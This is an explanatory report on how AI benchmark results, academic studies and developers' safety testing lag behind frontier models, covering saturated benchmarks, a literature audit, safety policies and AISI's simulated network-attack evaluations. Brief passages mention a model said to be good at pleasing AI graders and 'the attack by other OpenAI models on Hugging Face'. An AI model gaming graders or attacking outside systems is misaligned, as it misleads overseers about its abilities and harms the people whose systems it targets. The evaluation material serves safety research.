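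Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of sixteen-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. Extending a standard S-curve in the logarithm of task length puts the model's horizon, the length at which it would solve half the tasks, at about 91 hours. If it had solved 65% of the sixteen-hour tasks, the estimate would be 47 hours, and at 75% it would be 256 hours. If the suite has 20 sixteen-hour tasks, one more success or failure moves the success rate by five points.

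The METR suite is therefore close to saturation, so a chart that seems to level off at 16 hours can't show whether progress slowed down or sped up. The older values are still useful because they show how little a failure on a four-hour task in early 2025 could reveal about models a year later.

### When scores rise faster than usefulness

So far we have treated a higher score as a sign of a better model, but users may object that models don't feel a generation better every ten months. Some evidence supports this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out two weeks apart in July 2026 and have almost the same ECI (161.1 and 161.6), but they scored 7.8% and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3.

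A fourfold difference on one test therefore came with no clear difference in general capability. The Decoder reports that other independent tests suggested narrower gains for Opus 5. Anthropic has not explained the jump, but The Decoder considers specially labelled data and reinforcement learning aimed at such tasks plausible causes. That kind of training can produce a real skill that doesn't extend far beyond the benchmark. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals and are far less complex than the real world.

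Astra's results are similarly uneven. It gained about 55 points over Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found a gain of only 6 points on the Intelligence Index, which averages a wider range of tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites scores on an older version of that index from OpenAI's launch tables, where the gain was only 0.3 points, from 60.9 for Sol to 61.2 for Astra. The measured progress between two models can depend heavily on which tests go into the average.

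Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training text, can also raise a score without a matching gain in ability, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath raises a more specific concern because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Anthropic has no such access, and Fable 5 still reached 88% on Tier 4, so the advantage could account for at most the last ten points.

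Tests based on actual work should be less open to these problems. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI models' results on real research tasks and read them as flat, in a year when Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply. This is one writer's interpretation, and flat scores are as ambiguous on research tasks as on puzzles. The tasks could be faulty, or models could be completing more of the steps without finishing. But if Naam is right, models got much better at closed problems with checkable answers while improving little at the work of a research laboratory.

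Users noticed something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi calls it very intelligent but very unwise, because it can solve extremely hard problems and then misjudge what the user wanted. Most of the feedback in that post is negative, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the new models needed more work to be pleasant to use. thezvi also thinks that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That habit would raise scores on AI-graded tests without helping anyone. These are impressions, not measurements, but they concern a quality that none of the four benchmarks in the first table tests.

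But practical skills don't always lag. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2, released less than three months later, scored 64.9%. Hindustan Times, drawing on Anthropic's announcement, says the improvement extends to tasks Fable 5.2 wasn't explicitly trained on.

Scores on some benchmarks have risen slowly. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions that experts wrote in many academic subjects. Its best text-only score took about twenty months to rise 48 points, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose 62 points in less than six months. Progress among the newest models has been slower still. In OpenAI's table of scores with tools, Fable 5 has 63.8% and Fable 5.1, released three months later, has 65.0%. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath but has 57.2% here, which is lower than the score of Fable 5, a competitor released in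 June.

The test set-up also affects these scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 only 53% on the exam, and in 9% of the tasks the model refused or a fallback took over. To find out whether scores on the exam have stalled, one would have to compare runs with the same tools and treatment of refusals, and check the hardest questions for errors.

Scores on a newer test may rise more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves with repeated attempts. Epoch's first results suggest that models struggle with this. Most practical jobs require people to learn from experience, so this weakness could help explain why high scores on other benchmarks haven't brought equal gains at work. But EBR-bench is only a few months old, and ARC-AGI-3 looked just as hard a few months after its release.

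The ECI is an average of benchmark scores, so all of this applies to the ten-month estimate too. The estimate is probably fairly accurate for tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. For jobs that depend on judging what someone wants, or on learning over weeks, an old failure may last longer than the index suggests, and the only way to find out is to give a current model the same job.

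## How old the tested models are when results appear

Even when researchers give a current model an old test, the model may be out of date by the time anyone reads the results. A new generation of frontier models appears about every ten months, so a result that takes two years to reach readers describes a model more than two generations behind.

### From training to citation

Time passes at every step between the end of a model's training and the day someone cites a test of it:

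| Step | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use to release | OpenAI published results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August 2026 and released Astra on 3 September | at least 33 days |
| Release to first independent result | ARC Prize published scores for Astra on 3 September | none |
| Test to posted result | METR tested an early Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and posted the result on 8 May | 5 to 10 weeks |
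| Release to journal submission | GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and PLOS One received the study of life-science questions in December 2025 | 19 months |
| Submission to publication | PLOS One published that study in April 2026 | 4 months |
| Publication to citation | Gringras and Salahshoor cited an Oxford trial from February 2026 in September 2026 | 7 months |

Developers rarely announce when a training run ended, so the first public sign of a model is often something it produced. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company as crediting "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Outsiders couldn't tell how long that version had existed or how much it differed from the one OpenAI released a month later. OpenAI released Astra over several days, first to some organisations and then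 to paying ChatGPT users.

Independent test results can appear as soon as a model launches if the developer cooperates. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported ARC Prize's result on launch day. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on Astra's performance, so ARC Prize must have had access beforehand. It ran Astra in twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort. ARC Prize's listed costs for these runs total about $360,000, which few university groups could afford.

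METR also had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and tested an early version in March. Anthropic presented the model on 7 April, and the result appeared on METR's public chart a month later. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so even this fairly quick result described the company's latest model for only about a month.

Journals take longer, but peer review isn't always the main reason. PLOS One had the manuscript for only four of the 23 months between GPT-4o's release and the study's publication. The models are older still by the time the results are cited. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, was 28 months old when Gringras and Salahshoor cited the trial.

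### Models that outsiders cannot test

Researchers who test the newest released model are often testing something weaker than what developers have internally. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on research-level mathematics in February. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, published in May, came about while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not yet released. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances, including work by an unreleased research model.

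A study in August 2026 could have covered every model on sale and still missed Astra, which soon scored about twice as high as any of them on ARC-AGI-3 under the same conditions.

Announcements like these are good evidence that a model has done something at least once. OpenAI published versions of the ten August proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so mathematicians can verify them without using the model. The announcements are much weaker evidence of how reliably the model succeeds. OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000, but Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. The success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but only 1% if it had tried 1,000.

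First Proof is more informative in this respect, because outside experts chose its ten problems and OpenAI tried all of them. But OpenAI acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. For most unreleased models, outsiders see only the successes that the developer decides to publish, so they have no failures to reason from.

### What 18,574 papers tested

To find out how far behind published research is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 papers they found, and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law or education. Two people coded a sample of the papers by hand to check the model's screening.

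In the 12,668 papers where the comparison was possible, the strongest model tested scored a median of 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model publicly available at the time of the test, a gap of nearly a generation. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The gap between the frontier and the models in the papers widened by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period covered, so those models improved by roughly 8 points a year.

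The gap did not widen steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. GPT-4 was the most common main model throughout 2024, when it was probably still close enough to the frontier to keep the gap small. Reasoning models then raised the frontier, but GPT-4 remained the most common choice until autumn 2025. GPT-4o replaced it and was still the most common main model in early 2026, when it was nearly two years old.

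In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the strongest tested. Only 33 of those papers named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT".

The gap also varied by field and type of publication. The median was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. It was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review.

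### How the missing test dates affect the gap

Measuring how far a model was behind the frontier when it was tested requires knowing the test date. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave one. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

One example is a paper from 1 December 2025 that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an ECI of 142.0, and gave no test date. The rule puts the test in early June, when the best model was o3 at 147.1, so the gap is about 5 points. If the researchers had run the test just before publication, the best model would have been Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, and the gap would be 11 points. Assuming a delay of a year would put the test before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, so the rule would use its release date in February 2025, when o1 led with 142.7,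 and the gap would be less than a point.

Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with other assumed delays:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Widening per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For the 746 papers that gave a test date and had a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. That is close to the result for a one-year delay, so the assumed 180 days may be too short. But researchers who report their test dates may also choose models more carefully. These papers are not typical of the whole set, because 28% of medical papers gave a date and only 5% of coding papers did.

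Papers that refer only to "ChatGPT" add more uncertainty. The audit counts them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo by default. In 189 of these papers, the full text identified the actual model, and the default had overstated the gap in 119 cases and never understated it. The most generous alternative assumption, that the researchers used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, lowers the overall median gap to 2.21 points.

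Papers were behind the frontier under all of these assumptions, but the median gap is uncertain. At 12.5 points a year, it could be anywhere from about two to fourteen months of frontier progress.

For someone reading a paper on the day it appears, the frontier on that day matters more than the frontier during the test. The row that assumes no delay compares nearly all the papers' models with that day's frontier and doesn't require a guess about when the tests took place, so its 14.84 points may be the most useful figure for readers. The average gap has since grown. Papers published around April 2026 tested models that averaged 22.46 points below that month's frontier, partly because a minority still used very old ones.

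### Conclusions about "AI" and unreported settings

A reader can allow for an old model only if the paper makes clear which model it was. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the conclusions in 52.5% of abstracts were about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. The 52.5% corrects for the DeepSeek model missing about a quarter of the general conclusions that the human coders found. The two coders sometimes disagreed, and the estimate is 50.2% using one coder's judgements alone and 58.6% using the other's.

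Papers reported test settings even less often. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Among full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had tools during the test. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model, and none of the 705 education papers did.

The audit also found that, in fields where a comparison with people would be expected, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, had weak or unreported elicitation, and drew a general conclusion about AI without any human comparison.

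Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate how such choices can add up. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, each of which keeps only part of the remaining score, to reach 9.9%. Even nine downgrades that each kept 90% of the remaining score would together leave only 39% of the original.

The 9.9% is not a measurement of anything, however. Four of the nine steps also involve a change of model:

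| Downgrade | Share of the score kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 90% | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Lower tier | 88% | Claude Opus 4 to 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker harness | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four steps reduce the score from 80.8% to about 23%, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the settings from that of the weaker models. The reasoning, tier and harness figures come directly from scores on the benchmark, while the researchers estimated the other six from the nearest public comparisons. Multiplying the shares also assumes that each setting has the same effect regardless of the others, but extra reasoning may partly make up for a missing tool. The illustration is a fair warning about badly configured tests, but it doesn't estimate how much a typical paper understates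 its model's ability.

### The medical literature

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a test of it. They collected 11,628 records on language models in medicine from the PubMed database, covering January 2023 to June 2026. About half the records named a model they could date, and for these they calculated the lag using the newest model in the title or abstract.

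The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because a model that gets no further updates keeps aging. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Moving to newer models offset about 56% of the drift.

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use a model or not, are usually the strongest evidence about whether it helps, but only 84 of the records were randomised trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

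Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the choice of model explains the trials' longer lag better than the time it takes to plan and run a trial. About 62% of the trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped updating it, mostly GPT-3.5 or "ChatGPT", compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, the lag was almost the same for trials as for other studies. If they are right, researchers could make trials much more current just by choosing newer models.

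The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials tested a family that was still getting updates. The lag measure also tends to obscure how long a study took. A trial that names GPT-4 is counted as testing the latest GPT-4 version available at publication, even if the researchers used one from two years earlier. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in January 2023 and was published in 2025 is counted as choosing a discontinued model, although ChatGPT had nothing newer when the trial began. Some apparently poor choices of model may therefore reflect the time it takes to finish a trial.

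### What tests of older models can still show

As Gringras and Salahshoor warn, a paper can test an old model and still be right. They did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say which conclusions would change with a newer model.

They also checked whether papers with negative findings used older models than papers with positive ones, which might happen if critics picked weak models to make AI look bad. Overall, they found no such difference. After allowing for field, year and journal, negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, which could easily be chance. In two of the fourteen versions of the analysis, negative papers were further behind by a statistically significant amount, but by less than a point. Researchers of all views seem to use older models, so the delay affects favourable results too.

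Older models also remain in use. A hospital needs to know how well the model it has installed works, and a test of the newest model may not help. Anyone can keep running an old model whose parameters are public, such as Meta's Llama 3. Even a new model may be well behind the frontier, as GPT-5.5 Instant was.

A careful trial can also measure things that benchmarks leave out. The Oxford trial that Gringras and Salahshoor cite studied members of the public using chatbots for medical advice. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time he objected, ChatGPT was using GPT-5.2.

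Roose is right that the trial can't establish how good newer models' advice is. His objection applies less to the finding about users. If a patient leaves out an important symptom, a model with more medical knowledge still lacks that information. A newer model's follow-up questions might bring out the symptom, but a medical exam that gives the model a complete description of the case can't test this, so finding out would take another trial with real users.

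The three models came from different developers, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. But all three date from 2024, so we can learn little from their agreement about what later training might change. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the researchers registered the trial in advance and identified the models they tested. People who report the result as a claim about "AI" in general can still leave out which models were tested.

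In the same Axios article, Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argues that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. Both can be right. Developers can test their newest models long before anyone else, but they have an interest in the results and decide which ones to publish.

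Finlayson also says that AI companies spend their time on models that respond to problems other people have observed. If so, publishing a failure can help get it fixed, and reports of the best-known failures may be among the first to go out of date.

### Proposed reporting rules

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test language models. It has 13 items:

| Subject | What the paper should report |
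|---|---|
| Model | exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| Comparison | the model's tier within its family and the reason for choosing it; whether the paper claims to describe the frontier, models in ordinary use or only that tier; any human or other comparison |
| Settings | reasoning mode; amount of reasoning; tools and search; harness; prompts |
| Results | sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

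Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of model it claims to describe, or the reasoning mode, if the model has one. Reporting these would take about two sentences. The separate specification for the checklist instead bases rejection on a missing version or a missing test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules.

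Papers should be required to state the test date. Most omit it, which is one reason the audit's median gap is so uncertain. When a paper names only a product such as ChatGPT, the date may also be the best clue to which model gave the answers.

The reporting guideline CONSORT-AI already requires clinical trials to state the algorithm's version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half the randomised trials specified a version, compared with 83% of studies that compared models. They want journals to enforce the requirement when researchers submit a paper, and they want trials to report the date of access and the sampling settings too.

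That conclusion goes too far, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 96.9% of which gave the model version. Only 50.9% gave the date of the test, and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. So papers in leading medical journals usually give the version, but someone who reads only the abstract may not see it. The simplest fix is to name the model in the abstract too.

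Better reporting doesn't make the tested model newer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials use the newest model available when researchers register the study plan, and treat the model as a replaceable part. A trial of AI advice for patients could then switch to a newer model halfway through, but fewer people would use each model. If a trial with 600 participants switches after 300, the standard error of its estimate for each model is about 40% larger than if all 600 had used the same one.

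Newer models can also cost more to test. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access, because groups that can't afford it may have to use older models or free versions. They plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but a smaller gap would not by itself show that the checklist caused it.

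## Safety decisions that rest on an older model's results

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and choose safeguards partly based on the results. Failing a test suggests that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Thorough testing is slow and expensive, so developers don't repeat all of it for every release. They have to decide when the previous model's failure justifies releasing the next model with the same safeguards.

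### When a new model needs new tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, set capability thresholds at which Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards. A new model needed the full set of tests if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through them. That meant either an improvement on automated tests equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. For a model that met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary", although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

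Anthropic assumed that an older model's results still applied after small improvements. It compared each new model with the last fully tested one, rather than the last release, so that small improvements couldn't add up unnoticed. For example, three releases that are each worth a 1.6-fold increase in compute amount to slightly more than a fourfold increase. The assumption is weakest for abilities that appear suddenly, because a much smaller gain might then take a model past a threshold. But if full testing couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it.

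Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the fourfold and six-month limits. Under version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. A new release gets its own risk analysis between reports only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its published risk analyses. If Anthropic decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days. Each release still comes with a system card, a separate document about the model and its tests.

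Anthropic now uses its own judgement of what counts as a significant gain to decide how far to rely on an older model's results. There was a case for dropping the numerical threshold, since Anthropic had described measuring effective compute as an open research question, but outsiders can't check a judgement as easily as a number. The new rule lists chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research as risks, so it is unclear whether a jump in hacking ability alone would require a new analysis.

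Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every frontier model the company plans to release goes through automated tests, as does any other deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. OpenAI therefore doesn't assume that results carry over from one frontier model to the next, though it does for variants of the same model. If a model stayed below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

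That exception is hard to apply without some testing, because someone has to notice the increase. When Google trained PaLM further to make Minerva, anyone relying on PaLM's results would have missed a gain in mathematics that a quick automated test would have revealed. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests can understate a model's capabilities, and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

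In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) normally requires tests by independent outside evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip these tests if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The comparison is based on benchmark scores and features such as the model's architecture. Developers rarely know enough about a competitor's model to make this comparison, so they mostly compare their models with others of their own. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers needn't publish safety summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

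*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training a large, a medium and a small model (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. Applying a large model's safety results to its smaller siblings is much easier to defend than applying an old model's results to a better one. But similar average scores can hide large differences on a single test, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmarks used for the comparison need to be close to the dangerous capability.

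### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. About two months after Opus 4.6 came out, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

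Until then, no model had completed the attack, but that was a poor reason for confidence about the next model, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of finishing. Halving the failure rate per step would raise the average to about 22 steps and the chance of finishing to 47%. The calculation shows how a modest improvement can turn a failure into a success, although both models finished less often than this, probably because a few steps are much harder than the others.

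The completed attempts alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models had been equally good, all three successes would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The step counts and AISI's separate hacking exercises make the improvement more convincing. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

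Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily make the model bad at such attacks, because it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computing. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) became the first to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, though that increase could easily be luck. A rule that requires new tests only for new releases could miss a change like this between versions of the same model.

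People can also read too much into the successes. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Both simulations also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. The models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so a larger budget might have turned some failures into successes.

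### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological risks. Of the 153 novices, 77 had help from models available in mid-2025 and 76 did not. Four of those with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

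The results justified concluding that these models didn't enable most novices to complete the sequence, but not that the models made no difference. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

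A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that model help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide interval. If that gain were real and applied independently to three tasks in a row, it would make finishing all three about 2.7 times as likely. The completion figures suggest that the real effect on the sequence was smaller. But so few people finished that someone could have picked a number from the trial to support calling the models either harmless or dangerous.

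The trial supports even weaker claims about the next model. At the usual rate, the frontier would have moved about nine ECI points between mid-2025 and publication. Whether the result applies to newer models also depends on why people failed. If most of them lacked manual skill, a more knowledgeable model might not help much, and people could keep failing for several model generations. If the models gave wrong or confusing advice, a better one might fix the problem. The completion rates don't show which explanation is right. No similar trial using 2026 models seems to have come out by October 2026.

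Both companies define one of their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people with only basic technical training, so the trial addresses the right question. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required "strong evidence" that a model lacked the necessary skills before Anthropic could keep its lighter safeguards. The trial would not have met that standard, because its result is consistent with a near doubling of success.

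### The costs of testing more and of leaving a margin

The most direct way to avoid relying on carry-over is to test every new model fully. Anthropic's first policy required full testing at least every three months, and the company found that its teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that one round was three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. Rushed tests are more likely to produce false failures, so testing more often can raise a developer's confidence without giving it better evidence.

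OpenAI's approach takes less work. It runs automated tests on every frontier model and adds slower studies, such as laboratory work or expert attempts to misuse the model, when its safety advisers want more evidence. But the automated tests have to be hard enough for new models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower hacking exercises, even with a tight limit on tokens, so that set can no longer measure how much better a successor is. A trial like Hong and colleagues' can't be part of routine testing, because recruiting and training novices takes longer than the gap between releases.

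A safety margin sets the warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability, so that models can improve between tests without reaching that level. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, a sixfold margin leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because nobody could say confidently how large the margin should be. It also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but developers most need a margin when capabilities improve suddenly.

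A margin also depends on how fast models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose a regulator considers ten-hour tasks dangerous and tests models every six months. If the length doubles every eight months, the regulator has to set its threshold for restrictions at 5.9 hours to act before models reach ten. At the faster rate, the threshold has to be 4.1 hours. But if progress then slowed to the old rate, restrictions triggered at 4.1 hours would begin about ten months before any model could do ten-hour tasks.

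Forecasting from such trends takes little work and gives early warning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required informal forecasts alongside the tests. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded both of AISI's trends, so a developer who relied on the forecast alone would have underestimated both models. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The estimates for long tasks also rest on only six exercises of eight hours or more.

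Developers can also test checkpoints while a model is still in training. OpenAI does this under its framework when its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. These tests take computing power and staff time, and an unfinished model may not yet follow instructions well enough for the tests to reveal its capabilities. A checkpoint that passes gives the developer solid grounds for strengthening security before training continues. After a failure, the developer still has to judge how far the result applies to the finished model, and the two versions of Mythos Preview show that this judgment can also be wrong.

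### Restricting a model before its abilities are confirmed

Developers who don't want to rely on old failures may restrict a model for abilities they only expect it to have. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary but paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

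Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI has said that meeting the higher security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of this was a response to the attack by other OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rather than to Astra's expected abilities. On 1 September the company classified Astra as Critical, so by its own judgement this was not a false alarm, but the pauses would have caused the same expense and delays if it had been.

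If such a restriction costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous, it is worth imposing when the probability of danger exceeds C/L. For a loss 50 times the cost, that threshold is 2%. Suppose the probability was 10% before anyone looked at the predecessor's results, and the predecessor's failure halves the odds of danger. The probability falls to about 5%, which is still well above 2%, so the developer should keep the restriction. If the restriction cost a fifth of the possible loss, the threshold would be 20%, and the restriction wouldn't have been worth imposing even before the results were considered. In practice nobody knows L at all precisely, which is one reason people who agree about the test results can disagree about the decision.

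Restrictions can also make people less safe. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. If a developer withholds such a model from everyone, the people who would fix those flaws lose its help, whether or not the expected danger is real.

Some precautions are much less disruptive than a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, because the model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic also said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The report took staff time but delayed no research, and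 Anthropic could write it without first proving whether the model had crossed the threshold. More disruptive restrictions are easier to justify if the developer says in advance which test result would lift them. Otherwise they may stay in place long after someone could have checked whether the model had the expected ability.
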